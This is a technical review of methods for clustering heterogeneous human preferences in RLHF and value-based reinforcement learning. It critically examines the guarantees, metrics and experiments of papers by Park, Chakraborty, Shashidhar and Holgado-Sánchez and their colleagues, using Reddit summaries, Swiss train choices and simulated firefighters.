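### Clustering with a shared representation

Two papers brought these ideas into RLHF in 2024. Park, Liu and colleagues argued in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that fine-tuning a language model for each individual may be impractical, and proposed fine-tuning one for each cluster.

Their method first learns a shared representation, a function that turns each answer into a short list of d features. Everyone's comparisons contribute to it, and during this stage each person has their own weights on the features. The method then freezes the representation and fits one set of d weights per cluster by maximizing

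(1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ Σⱼ log pₖ(i, j)

This is the hard EM objective without the cluster sizes. Once the learner has the weights, it assigns each person to the cluster whose reward model gives their choices the highest probability, and each cluster gets its own chatbot.

The shared representation greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose a language model describes each answer with 4,096 numbers, and 1,000 people supply comparisons. Fitting a separate linear reward model for each person would require estimating about 4.1 million weights. If a linear map first reduces the 4,096 numbers to 16 features, the map has about 65,500 weights and each person has 16, which makes about 81,500 in total. Fitting 16 weights for each of five clusters, instead of for each person, would only lower the total to about 65,600. Clustering then helps mainly because each set of 16 weights is fitted to a whole cluster's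 comparisons rather than one person's.

Because the clusters share a representation, none of their models can use a distinction that the representation has lost. If the 16 features don't record whether an answer is condescending, the choices of people who care about condescension will look noisy.

### What the guarantee covers

Park and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much reward people lose by getting their cluster's chatbot instead of the best one for them personally. Averaged over people, and leaving out two terms that also shrink as data accumulate, the limit has the form

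average loss ≤ c κ [ (log(2K/δ) + dK log(n/d)) / n + D² ]^(1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons per person, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails and c is a constant. κ measures how flat the preference curve gets at extreme scores. It is never below 4, and if scores range from −2 to 2 it is about 57.

D is the average "label discrepancy" between a person and their cluster. A person's discrepancy is the largest gap, across all the reward functions the method could learn, between how well a function predicts that person's choices on average and how well it predicts their cluster's. It's zero for someone whose choices follow the same pattern as the cluster's.

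The formula shows the trade-off in choosing K. More clusters increase the first term, because there are more weights to learn, but should reduce D, because people can join a cluster that suits them better. Because of the fourth root, halving the limit when D is zero takes about sixteen times as many comparisons per person.

I would not read much into the size of this limit, to put it in a statistician's voice, and the arithmetic supports that reluctance.

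With two clusters, 16 weights each, 5,373 comparisons per person and a 5% chance of failure, the first term alone contributes 0.43 after the fourth root but before multiplication by κ and c. The limit also doesn't improve when more people with the same number of comparisons join a cluster, although the point of clustering is to pool their data. Park and colleagues adapt their lemma from a 2020 study of federated learning that required enough examples per cluster, whereas their version needs enough comparisons from each person for the number of weights.

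The proof assumes that the shared features can express everyone's true reward function, and that the comparisons cover the kinds of answers a trained chatbot might give. It also applies only to the exact maximum of the clustered objective. EM may stop at a local optimum, and the theorem doesn't guarantee how good that optimum is.

### A version without reward models

For practical use, Park and colleagues offer an algorithm called ClusterDPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become relative to the original model. Each cluster is therefore a complete language model, and the algorithm works as follows:

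1. Pick K people at random and train one language model on each person's comparisons. Assign everyone else to clusters at random.
2. Pick K people at random again, and move each to the cluster whose language model best explains their choices.
3. Update each language model for a few steps, using only the people just picked who belong to its cluster.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for a fixed number of rounds, then assign everybody to their best cluster.

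This is hard EM on small random batches. It has the same weakness as starting from K random people, who may not cover every cluster. With five equally large clusters, five random people miss 1.6 clusters on average. Some language models will also not be updated in a given round.

Park and colleagues tested reward-model versions of their methods on a dataset in which paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. They took the five workers with the most comparisons, used 5,373 comparisons from each for training and 1,238 for validation, and fitted two clusters. For the clustered models, they trained either only a new final layer on top of a language model, or that layer and the top 30% of the language model's layers. With LLaMA3 8B, the clustered model with more trainable layers predicted the workers' choices significantly better than a pooled model did (p < 0.006, over three runs), and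 the researchers conclude that the more flexible representation is necessary.

Five people in two clusters is a very small population, though, and workers with over 5,000 comparisons each need clustering least. The result shows that these workers differed in ways a model could learn, but we can't conclude from it that clustering works for hundreds of people with ten comparisons each.

### Recovering simulated groups

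The other 2024 method is the reward-learning step of MaxMin-RLHF. Chakraborty and colleagues start with K pretrained reward models. They assign each person to the model under which the product of that person's choice probabilities is highest, then refit each model to the people assigned to it, using the usual penalty, and repeat both steps. Like Park and colleagues, they use hard assignment and ignore cluster sizes.

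They tested it on annotators simulated by GPT-4, with 60 in the training data, split evenly between two groups with opposite instructions. They used three pairs of groups, which wanted different kinds of answers: for primary-school pupils or for PhD students, concise or highly informative, and friendly and humorous or unfriendly. The researchers report similarly good results on all three pairs, with every annotator in the correct cluster after the fourth iteration.

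So hard EM can find groups when they exist and differ sharply. The test was about as favourable as possible. The researchers knew there were two groups, the groups were the same size (so leaving out cluster sizes did no harm), and each simulated annotator followed a single instruction. Real annotators who mildly favour shorter answers would be much harder to sort.

### A test on real annotators

In January 2026, Shashidhar and colleagues studied the Reddit summaries again, with more people. They kept the 40 workers who appeared in both the training and test data, and used 21 of them for the main experiment. They trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small language model, to predict choices while learning an embedding for each worker. Each embedding was a list of 8 or 16 numbers meant to capture that worker's preferences. They then split the 21 workers into two groups by their 16-number embeddings and trained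 a reward model for each group, using 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing.

| Model | Share of choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Pooled, all 21 workers | 52.133% |
| Group 1 | 53.221% |
| Group 2 | 52.702% |

The paper presents this as a test of Park and colleagues' approach, but it assigns people to clusters differently. Park's method puts each person in the cluster whose reward model best explains their choices, and updates the assignments as the models change. The paper instead grouped people by their embeddings before fitting any group models. Its printed objective also omits the step that selects each person's best cluster, so following it literally would fit the same pooled model K times.

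The gains are 1.1 and 0.6 percentage points over a pooled model whose accuracy is barely above chance. Shashidhar and colleagues give one accuracy figure per model and no error bars. If the 21 workers supplied a proportional share of the 78,500 filtered training comparisons, and the groups were about equal in size, each group's test set would contain roughly 6,000 comparisons. An accuracy measured on that many has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so gains of this size could easily be due to chance. The table also compares the pooled model's accuracy on everybody with each group model's accuracy on its own members. A fairer test would score the pooled model on each group separately and include two groups drawn at random.

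The embeddings give another reason for doubt. For the 8-number version, the paper lists seven pairs of workers as strongly similar or strongly opposed, with similarities beyond ±0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1. But 21 random lists of eight numbers would contain seven or eight such pairs on average. In the 16-number version, which the researchers used for the split, the most notable pairs are different, and their similarities reach only 0.45 and −0.38. These workers may well have had different tastes, as the earlier result with five of the most prolific annotators suggests, but the embeddings offer little evidence that the algorithm found them.

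## How can each group be described by the weight it gives to named values?

The cluster models described so far predict choices without naming the values behind them. In their 2025 paper on the value systems of societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have the developer list the relevant values in advance, such as speed, thrift and comfort. Their algorithm then learns one grounding for the whole population and a set of value weights for each cluster.

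Describing groups this way requires both people's overall choices, which every clustering method needs, and their judgements about a single value, such as which of two trains is more comfortable, regardless of which they would take. People only compare two options at a time, so nobody has to rate comfort on a numerical scale, and different people can judge different pairs.

### Measuring the fit

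The quality of a clustering depends on how often its models' predictions differ from people's stated preferences. Let p be a model's predicted probability that the first of two options is preferred, computed with the Bradley–Terry formula. Let y be 1 if the person preferred the first option, 0 if they preferred the second and 0.5 if they were indifferent. The disagreement δ(p, y) is 0 if p and y are both above 0.5, both below 0.5 or both equal to 0.5, and 1 otherwise. A prediction of 0.51 counts the same as a prediction of 0.99. When the person is indifferent, the prediction nearly always counts as an error, because a neural network almost never outputs exactly 0.5.

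The *discordance* between person i and model m is the average disagreement over the person's nᵢ comparisons:

dᵢ(m) = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ δ(pₘ(j), yᵢⱼ)

*Representativeness* measures how well people's own clusters describe them. If m(i) is the model of person i's cluster and there are N people,

representativeness = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ(m(i))

*Coherence* is the equivalent for the grounding. For each value v,

coherence(v) = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ(v)

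where dᵢ(v) is the share of person i's judgements about v that the grounding contradicts. The coherence of the whole grounding is the average over the values.

*Conciseness* compares the clusters with each other. It is the share of comparisons on which two clusters' models would choose differently, taken for the most similar pair of clusters:

conciseness = min over k ≠ l of (1/N) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ δ(pₖ(j), pₗ(j))

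A high conciseness value means that no two clusters are near-duplicates. The name is a little misleading, because there can still be many clusters. Conciseness is undefined when there is only one cluster.

Suppose Ana and Dan from the earlier example are in one cluster, Ben and Carla are in another, and each of them makes ten comparisons. The cluster models contradict one choice each by Ana and Ben and two each by Dan and Carla. The average discordance is 0.15, so representativeness is 0.85. If the two models rank the options differently in 40% of the comparisons, conciseness is 0.40.

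More clusters tend to raise representativeness and lower conciseness. To balance the two, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapt the Dunn index, a standard measure of cluster quality that divides the smallest distance between clusters by the largest distance within one. Their version is

index = conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

which is 0.40 / 0.15, or 2.67, in the example. At that level, the index favours giving up a point of representativeness whenever this gains more than 2.67 points of conciseness.

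This index divides by an average, whereas the original Dunn index divides by a maximum, so any one person has little effect on the result. In a population of 388, one person whose cluster gets every choice wrong lowers representativeness by about a quarter of a point. Many other clustering measures are impractical here because they need a distance between one person and another, and two people who compared different pairs of options have no shared answers from which to calculate it. A model can make a prediction for any pair of options, so the distance between a person and a model, or between two models, can always be calculated.

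### Why the grounding can't come first

Learning has two levels. The lower level searches for the most coherent groundings. The upper level uses only those groundings and chooses the weights, number of clusters and assignment of people to clusters that maximize the index.

Learning the grounding from the value judgements and freezing it before fitting the weights would be simpler, but it can fail. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give a small counterexample with three options and two values. A person ranks the options A, C, B on the first value and B, C, A on the second, and overall prefers A to B and B to C. The table shows two groundings that reproduce all of the person's value judgements, and the total scores each gives with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

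| Option | First grounding | Total | Second grounding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.60 | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.40 | (0, 1) | 0.40 |
| C | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.30 | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.46 |

With the first grounding, these weights give the right overall order. With the second, they put C ahead of B, and no other weights would give the right order, because preferring A to B requires a larger weight on the first value than on the second, and preferring B to C requires the reverse. The second grounding places C on the straight line between A and B, so C's total always lies between theirs and C can never come last.

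Both groundings have a coherence of 1, so a developer who looked only at value judgements could end up with either. If they ended up with the second, they would wrongly conclude that a weighted sum can't describe this person. The two-level formulation avoids this mistake by using the overall choices to select between equally coherent groundings.

The same flexibility makes the results harder to interpret. Judgements about comfort determine the order of the options they cover, but they don't determine how far apart the scores are, and they may not cover every pair. The algorithm fills in the rest in the way that best predicts people's choices.

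### The algorithm

The grounding consists of one neural network per value, which turns an option's features into a score. Each cluster has one free number ω for each value, and the softmax function converts these numbers into weights:

wᵥ = exp(ωᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(ωᵤ)

This keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to one. For example, free numbers of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

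Training uses hard EM, as in the MaxMin-RLHF algorithm. The M-step adjusts the networks and the weights to reduce

loss = misfit − separation + Σᵥ λᵥ · (grounding loss for v)

The misfit is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on people's choices, calculated using their own cluster's value system. The grounding loss is the same kind of loss on their judgements about one value.

The separation term stands in for conciseness. Gradient training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, whereas conciseness is a count that stays constant until some prediction crosses one half. The algorithm therefore uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

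JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2, where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The substitute for conciseness averages the divergence between two clusters' predictions over all comparisons, and uses the value for the most similar pair of clusters. It doesn't always rise and fall with conciseness. Conciseness counts predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 as one disagreement, and does the same for 0.55 and 0.45, but their divergences are 0.37 and 0.005. It ignores the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 because both favour the same option, but their divergence is 0.06. Subtracting the substitute term during training pushes clusters apart even where the data don't require it, so high conciseness after training is partly a result of the method and not only of differences in the population.

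The λs are Lagrange multipliers, which here work as adjustable penalty rates. Each starts at a low value. While the coherence for a value is below the best level reached so far, the algorithm keeps raising the penalty rate for that value, and once coherence is back at its best, the rate slowly decays. This gives the grounding priority over the fit to people's choices, and the developer doesn't need to know beforehand how much coherence is achievable. (The printed formula subtracts the grounding term, which would reward bad groundings. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give pseudocode that adds it, so the minus sign is evidently a slip.)

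Since EM can stop at a poor solution, an outer loop modelled on evolutionary algorithms keeps a memory of several candidate solutions. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. Pick a candidate from the memory, with a higher probability for those with a better index.
2. Occasionally mutate it, by deleting a cluster and scattering its members or by creating a new cluster and moving some people into it. A mutation also adds random noise to the networks and weights.
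3. Improve it with a few rounds of EM.
4. Store the result, replacing an existing candidate if the new one is at least as good on coherence, number of clusters, conciseness and representativeness, and better on at least one of them.

When the memory is full, the algorithm discards the candidates with the most clusters first, but always keeps the most coherent candidate and the one with the best index. For the Swiss survey, a search with up to two clusters took about an hour and a half on a laptop, and one with up to twelve took about five hours.

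### Three groups of Swiss train travellers

The train journeys in the Swiss survey differed in travel time, cost, number of interchanges and headway (the interval between trains). The dataset's documentation, *apollo_swissRouteChoiceData*, describes these as stated choices, so people picked from descriptions and didn't have to take the train or pay for it. The average journey took about 53 minutes and cost about 20 francs, according to the data dictionary from Apollo, a software package for modelling choices.

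Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The survey hadn't asked about values, so they generated the value judgements themselves. For every traveller, the faster journey counted as more time-efficient and the cheaper one as more cost-efficient. A journey counted as more comfortable if it had both a shorter headway and fewer interchanges.

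The learned groundings had a coherence of 1.000 for all three values. Coherence ordinarily shows whether people agree on what a value means. Here it shows only that the networks learned three rules the researchers had written, so it remains untested whether Swiss travellers agree on what comfort means.

The next table gives average results over ten runs with different random starting points, for one cluster and for three. The trip purposes come from the survey, and the algorithm didn't use them.

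| Group | People | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Representativeness | Business trips | Shopping trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one cluster | 388 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.807 | 9% | 8% |
| Comfort cluster | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.865 | 6% | 9% |
| Time cluster | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.797 | 23% | 3% |
| Cost cluster | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.816 | 3% | 16% |

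With three clusters, overall representativeness was 0.845, which is 3.8 points higher than with one cluster. Almost all of this gain probably went to the two smaller groups, because the comfort cluster's value system is nearly the same as the single value system. If the two systems fit the comfort cluster equally well, the single value system reproduced only about 69% of the choices of the other 126 people, a third of the population, and giving them their own clusters raised this to 80%.

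The paper's table gives a conciseness of 0.429, but the text gives 46.1% as the share of preferences expressed by one value system that the others can't represent. The table's figure is more plausible, since dividing it by 0.155 gives the reported index of 2.770. With either figure, only about four of a person's nine choices distinguish the two most similar value systems, so assigning the person to one or the other depends on those four.

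### Business trips and shopping trips

The algorithm didn't use trip purposes, so they offer a partial check on whether the clusters correspond to anything real. The percentages work out to about 37 business travellers, of whom about 20 were in the time cluster. A random group of 88 would contain about eight business travellers, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. It also makes sense for people travelling for work to care more about time than cost.

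The link between the cost cluster and shopping is much weaker. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report a share of shoppers 92% above average, but in a cluster of 38 this means about six people instead of three. A random group of that size would have at least six shoppers a little less than one time in ten. They also report that the pattern was consistent across ten runs, but every run used the same 388 people, so the consistency shows that the search is stable, not that the pattern would recur in another sample.

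Members of the cost cluster also had incomes 9% below average and less access to a car, while the time cluster had incomes 10% above average. (The paper gives incomes in dollars, but the dataset's documentation gives them in Swiss francs.) These differences fit the researchers' interpretation, but most members of every cluster don't match its stereotype. More than three-quarters of the time cluster weren't traveling for business, and leisure was the most common reason for traveling in all three clusters.

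The weights may also reflect the purpose of a trip rather than a traveller's lasting priorities. A business traveller whose employer pays for the ticket has little reason to consider the cost, but might choose the cheapest train for a family holiday. The survey recorded only one trip purpose per person, so it can't separate the two explanations. *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) treats people's value systems as dependent on context and proposes a model that learns them that way. If value systems do depend on context, "people on trips where time matters" may be a more accurate name for the cluster than "people who value time".

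### Does the comfort score measure comfort?

With one cluster, comfort had a weight of 0.99, and time and cost had almost none. Swiss travellers probably don't ignore ticket prices, though.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest an explanation. In 28% of the comparisons, neither journey was better on both headway and interchanges, so their rule didn't determine which was more comfortable. They let the comfort network predict anything in these cases. The networks' inputs also include time and cost, and the paper doesn't mention withholding these from the comfort network. In about 980 comparisons, the network could therefore learn to rate a journey as "comfortable" because people chose it, perhaps for being cheap, without losing any coherence.

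Comfort in the ordinary sense probably plays a part. Suppose comfort alone determines the network's predictions. Even if the network got every comparison right that the researchers' rule left undecided, it must have been right in at least 73% of the others to reach 80.7% overall. In those others it had to follow the rule, so people seem to have chosen the journey with fewer interchanges and more frequent trains most of the time, although that journey may often have been faster or cheaper too. When values go together like this, it is hard to tell from people's choices which one mattered. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had the same difficulty in a simulated study of road routes, where correlations between values made it harder to learn even a single traveller's value system.

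The weights are also hard to interpret because the three networks' scores may be on different scales. The final step of each network keeps its scores below zero but sets no lower limit, and nothing in the published set-up puts the networks on a common scale. A reader would therefore need the grounding scores as well as the weights to know what drives the predictions. The researchers list the difficulty of interpreting the learned groundings as a limitation.

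They also ran several variants that show how much depends on the grounding:

| Method | Clusters | Representativeness | Coherence (time, cost, comfort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding first, then weights | 1 | 0.750 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Both together | 1 | 0.807 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Both together | 3 | 0.845 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Penalty rates fixed at 0.01 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.64, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Penalty rates fixed at 0.01 | 3 | 0.864 | 0.92, 0.79, 0.90 |
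| No named values | 1 | 0.964 | about 0.5 or lower |

Learning the grounding and the weights together, instead of one after the other, raised representativeness by 5.7 points. The researchers rightly take this as practical support for the two-level formulation, but it also means that adapting the meaning of the values to people's choices improved the fit more than going from one cluster to three. When the grounding was learned first, nothing in training pushed the comfort network to include price or speed.

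As expected, low penalty rates improve the fit but reduce coherence. Oddly, though, the result with three clusters is worse than the result with one. Three value systems can always match a single one on the same data by copying it, so either the search stopped short of the best solution or some fit was lost in keeping the clusters apart. The number of training steps may be part of the reason. The researchers note that each candidate in the memory received about 1,000 steps at most, while the main one-cluster experiment used 5,000.

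The groups were also quite different when low penalty rates made the algorithm enforce the definitions of the values less strictly, even though the travellers, their choices and the three values were the same. One cluster of 166 people weighted cost and comfort about equally, one of 149 cared mostly about comfort and one of 73 cared almost only about cost. No cluster put its main weight on time. The paper doesn't report how much the results for this variant varied between runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

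### Two groups, three, or as many as allowed

The researchers ran the search with maximums of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 12 clusters, and it used the maximum every time. They attribute this to hard EM, because an additional cluster is nearly always the best fit for somebody. Neither the separation term nor the rule for discarding candidates with more clusters was enough to counteract this, so the researchers in effect chose the number of groups by setting the maximum.

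The index is supposed to guide the choice of how many clusters to use, and it was highest with two. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose three because two clusters barely improved on the representativeness of one, while three gave a clearer gain and were still well separated. This is a reasonable judgement, but it sets aside the quantity the algorithm was designed to maximize. The index also can't show whether clustering is worthwhile, because it is undefined for a single cluster. The researchers answered that question by comparing representativeness directly, and they say their choice of index needs more experimental support.

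In the 2026 follow-up, which extends the method to sequences of actions, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues replaced the index with

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

where lower is better. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when two clusters make identical choices, and it gives more importance to representativeness. By this measure, three clusters of Swiss travellers score 0.108. Two clusters would beat them only if their value systems disagreed on more than about 71% of comparisons. So the new score might well have selected three groups where the old one selected two, with no change in the data. The newer version also merges clusters if their weights on every value differ by less than 0.05.

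### No choices held back

Adding groups usually improves how well a clustering fits the data used to create it, so a fair comparison needs choices left out of training. The paper describes no test on such choices for the Swiss survey. The algorithm learned from all 3,492 choices, and the reported representativeness measures how well it reproduced them.

Some of the gain from clustering could therefore be due to chance. Suppose everyone shares one value system but departs from it at random in 19.3% of their choices. If there are two other value systems that each disagree with it on 43% of comparisons, and each person joins whichever of the three reproduces the most of their nine choices, representativeness rises by about 1.5 points even though there are no real groups. The observed gain was 3.8 points, so under these assumptions chance would explain only part of it. But the real algorithm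 also fitted the value systems and the grounding to the same choices, so overfitting could have contributed more than 1.5 points.

The model without named values is even harder to interpret. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fitted one ordinary reward model with the same network architecture to everyone's choices. It reproduced 96.4% of them, but its coherence was around chance level or lower. They conclude that people's preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values, and that their method gives up some accuracy to explain preferences in terms of values.

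Memorization is another possible explanation. The networks have over 2,500 parameters for 3,492 choices. Each traveller also saw different pairs of journeys, so no two people gave opposite answers to the same question. A flexible enough reward model could give each journey whatever score suited the one person who judged it, and so fit the choices almost perfectly even if people's tastes differed sharply. The 96.4% therefore can't show that the travellers had similar preferences, or that using named values reduces accuracy on new choices by 12 points.

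A simple test of the method on this survey would be to learn the groups from seven of each person's choices and predict the other two. The method could also be compared with the latent-class models that economists use. Apollo's *LC no covariates output* (2025) and *EM LC no covariates output* (2025) report results from such models for the same 388 people, the second for a version fitted by EM. Latent-class models usually put weights directly on attributes such as minutes and francs, so they don't need a grounding that could absorb other influences. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compare their method only with variants of itself and with the reward model without named values.

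In the 2026 follow-up, they retested a slightly modified version of the algorithm on simulated people, this time holding back half of each person's comparisons as a test set. Coherence on these comparisons averaged between 0.63 and 0.86, depending on the task and the value, and they conclude that the algorithm did not generalize. The simulated tasks involved long sequences of actions, which are more complicated than a choice between two trains, so the Swiss groundings and weights may generalize better.

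## Can such groups be learned when decisions unfold over time?

Unlike a traveller choosing a train, a robot or software assistant takes many actions in a row, and each action changes what it can usefully do next. In a 2026 follow-up, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended their clustering method to such problems. The new algorithm, SVSL-P, also learns a way of acting for each cluster.

Such a problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and a rule for how likely each next state is, given only the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results. Here each step earns a reward vector with one entry per value, instead of the usual single reward, and adding up the vectors gives the trajectory's total on each value. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy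 does better on one value without doing worse on another, and the Pareto front is the set of all such policies.

Suppose three firefighters are choosing between plans for a burning building. They care about professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives at all costs). The numbers in brackets are each plan's totals on the two values, and the other numbers are weighted sums.

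| Firefighter | Weight on professionalism | Weight on proximity | Methodical plan (7, 4) | Balanced plan (6, 5) | Rescue-first plan (3, 5.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.60 | 5.20 | 5.08 |
| Femi | 0.45 | 0.55 | 5.35 | 5.45 | 4.43 |
| Gil | 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.65 | 5.55 | 4.17 |

All three plans are on the Pareto front. The balanced plan is best for anyone whose weight on professionalism is between one-sixth and one-half. Eva and Femi both want it, but they disagree about which of the other two plans is better, so people with different preferences can want the same policy. Femi's and Gil's weights are closer together than Eva's and Femi's, yet Femi and Gil want different plans, much as Ana and Carla chose different trains.

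Some plans on the Pareto front also aren't the best under any weighted sum. For example, a fourth plan with totals of (5, 5.1) would be Pareto-optimal, but no weights would make it the best of the four. SVSL-P therefore can't represent a group whose favourite plan is such a compromise.

### What people have to answer

In SVSL-P, a person sees two trajectories and says which they prefer overall, then which better serves each value. They can also answer that the two are equal. With two values, the person gives three answers per pair.

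SVSL-P builds on PbMORL, which Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) designed in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* to learn policies for the whole range of possible weights. PbMORL assumes a teacher who can compare two trajectories under any weights the algorithm proposes. A person would have to say, for example, which rescue is better if professionalism counted for 0.37 and proximity for 0.63, which few people could do reliably. With SVSL-P, people only have to answer questions about their own priorities and their understanding of each value, which is much more reasonable.

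Neither method has a separate option for "I can't compare these". Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that this answer is informative because it shows where a person's objectives conflict. Recording it as a tie can mislead a learner that fits weights. In the table, only someone with a weight of about 0.29 on professionalism would be exactly indifferent between the methodical and rescue-first plans, so a firefighter who couldn't decide would appear to have that weight. But adding this fourth answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats incomparability in the way they require has a convex loss, so the learner may get stuck at a poor solution.

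### How SVSL-P works

The algorithm starts with a fixed set of comparisons from each person. It runs the earlier method, hard EM with an evolutionary search, until representativeness and the coherence of every value reach 0.85. It then acts in the simulated environment and repeats the following steps:

1. Pick one cluster's weights at random and take an action. This is usually the action that the current policy rates highest for those weights, and occasionally a random one.
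2. At regular intervals (every 500 actions in the firefighter task), show a random group of people new pairs of trajectories from the stored experience.
3. Run two rounds of EM on the answers to update the clusters, weights and grounding, then recalculate the stored rewards with the new grounding.
4. After every action, improve the policy using a sample of stored experience.

The new questions matter because a reward model can predict people's choices in a fixed dataset and still fail when used to train a policy. Training searches for behaviour that the reward model scores highly, including behaviour that nobody has judged. With SVSL-P, people compare trajectories that the current policies produce, and their answers can correct the reward model where its scores are too high.

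All clusters share one policy network. For a given state, action and set of weights, it estimates how much of each value the agent will accumulate from then on. The training method, envelope Q-learning, moves each estimate towards

r(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a′, w′)

where r is the learned reward vector, s′ is the next state, and γ discounts later rewards (it was 1 in the firefighter task, so there was no discounting). The algorithm chooses the next action a′ and the weights w′ to maximize w · Q(s′, a′, w′), where w is the set of weights it is training for. Because w′ can differ from w, a good course of action learned for one cluster can also improve the policy for another. To get a cluster's policy, the developer supplies its weights to the network.

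### A score that puts fit first

SVSL-P judges a clustering by the newer score, an adapted Ray–Turi index equal to (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness), where lower is better. The ordinary version would be (1 − representativeness) / conciseness, which is the reciprocal of the 2025 index, so the two rank clusterings in the same order. Adding 1 to the denominator changes the ranking in favour of representativeness.

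In the earlier example with the four travellers, a point of representativeness was worth 2.67 points of conciseness under the old index and is worth 9.3 under the new one. At the levels SVSL-P reached in the firefighter task, it is worth about 33, so the score barely discourages near-duplicate clusters.

The separation term in the loss function also changed. It used to measure the difference between the two most similar clusters, but now it sums the differences between all pairs. This makes training smoother, but the sum can also grow when clusters that are already far apart move further apart, even if the closest pair gets no further apart.

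### Firefighters and cars

The researchers tested SVSL-P only on simulated people. In the firefighter task, an agent can evacuate occupants, contain the fire, attack it aggressively, prepare equipment or gather information. Gathering information for the first time adds 1 to the professionalism score and subtracts 0.5 from the proximity score. In the car task, a car has to reach its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumpy ground (comfort).

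To create the groups, the researchers trained policies on the true rewards for 50 evenly spaced sets of weights and kept one set for each distinct point on the resulting front. This gave five value systems for the firefighter task and 14 for the car task. They then created three people per system for the firefighter task (15 in total) and two per system for the car task (28 in total). Everyone shared the same true grounding, so the assumption that people agree on what the values mean was correct by construction. Each person had 100 comparisons for the initial clustering and 100 for testing.

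They compared SVSL-P with PbMORL and with SVSL, the earlier clustering method that uses only the fixed data. PbMORL doesn't form clusters, so they gave it a grid of evenly spaced weights, assigned each person to the weights that fitted best, and dropped any weights that no one was assigned to.

Two measures describe the quality of the policies. Hypervolume is the area (or volume, with three values) of all the results that at least one learned policy matches or beats, measured from a chosen reference point. From a reference point of (0, 0), the balanced plan alone has a hypervolume of 30, and all three plans together have 35.8. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines maximum utility loss as the most that any user could lose by choosing from the learned policies instead of all the optimal ones. If only the balanced plan were available, the maximum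 loss would be 1, for someone who cares only about professionalism and would get 6 instead of 7.

The table gives averages over ten runs. The policy measures use only the policies of the final clusters, and the car hypervolumes are in units of 100,000.

| Task and method | Clusters found | Representativeness | Conciseness | Hypervolume | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, SVSL | 2 | 0.915 | 0.163 | 0.0 | 46.7 |
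| Firefighters, PbMORL | 2 to 4 | 0.922 | 0.067 | 31.4 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters, SVSL-P | 4 or 5 | 0.968 | 0.049 | 38.8 | 0.17 |
| Cars, SVSL | 1 to 5 | 0.771 | 0.051 | 0.475 | 18.6 |
| Cars, PbMORL | 5 to 9 | 0.890 | 0.031 | 1.191 | 1.78 |
| Cars, SVSL-P | 4 to 6 | 0.908 | 0.044 | 1.175 | 1.52 |

Policies trained on the true rewards had hypervolumes of 40.5 and 1.233. In the firefighter task, SVSL-P found four clusters in 80% of runs and all five in the other 20%.

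### Good predictions, useless policies

The most striking result is that SVSL predicted 91.5% of the held-out choices in the firefighter task, yet its policies were useless. Totals on the true front are between about 4 and 7.5 on each value, so a loss of 46.7 means that for some weights even the best learned policy scored around −40. A pointless action, such as preparing equipment that is already prepared, scores −1 on both values, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the simulated firefighters must have taken pointless or disastrous actions most of the time.

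One possible reason is that trajectories differ in length. If the learned reward is 0.2 too high at every step, a ten-step rescue gets 2 extra points and a fifty-step rescue gets 10, so the policy may learn to waste time. Whatever the cause, a developer who plans to train policies on cluster models can't rely on the models' accuracy on a fixed dataset.

SVSL-P's higher representativeness could come from its better grounding rather than from finding better groups. Its grounding had a coherence of 0.967 for professionalism and 0.951 for proximity, compared with about 0.86 on both for SVSL. A poor grounding causes wrong predictions even when everybody is in the right cluster. The researchers could have separated the two effects by fitting different numbers of clusters, including just one, on the same grounding, but they report no such test.

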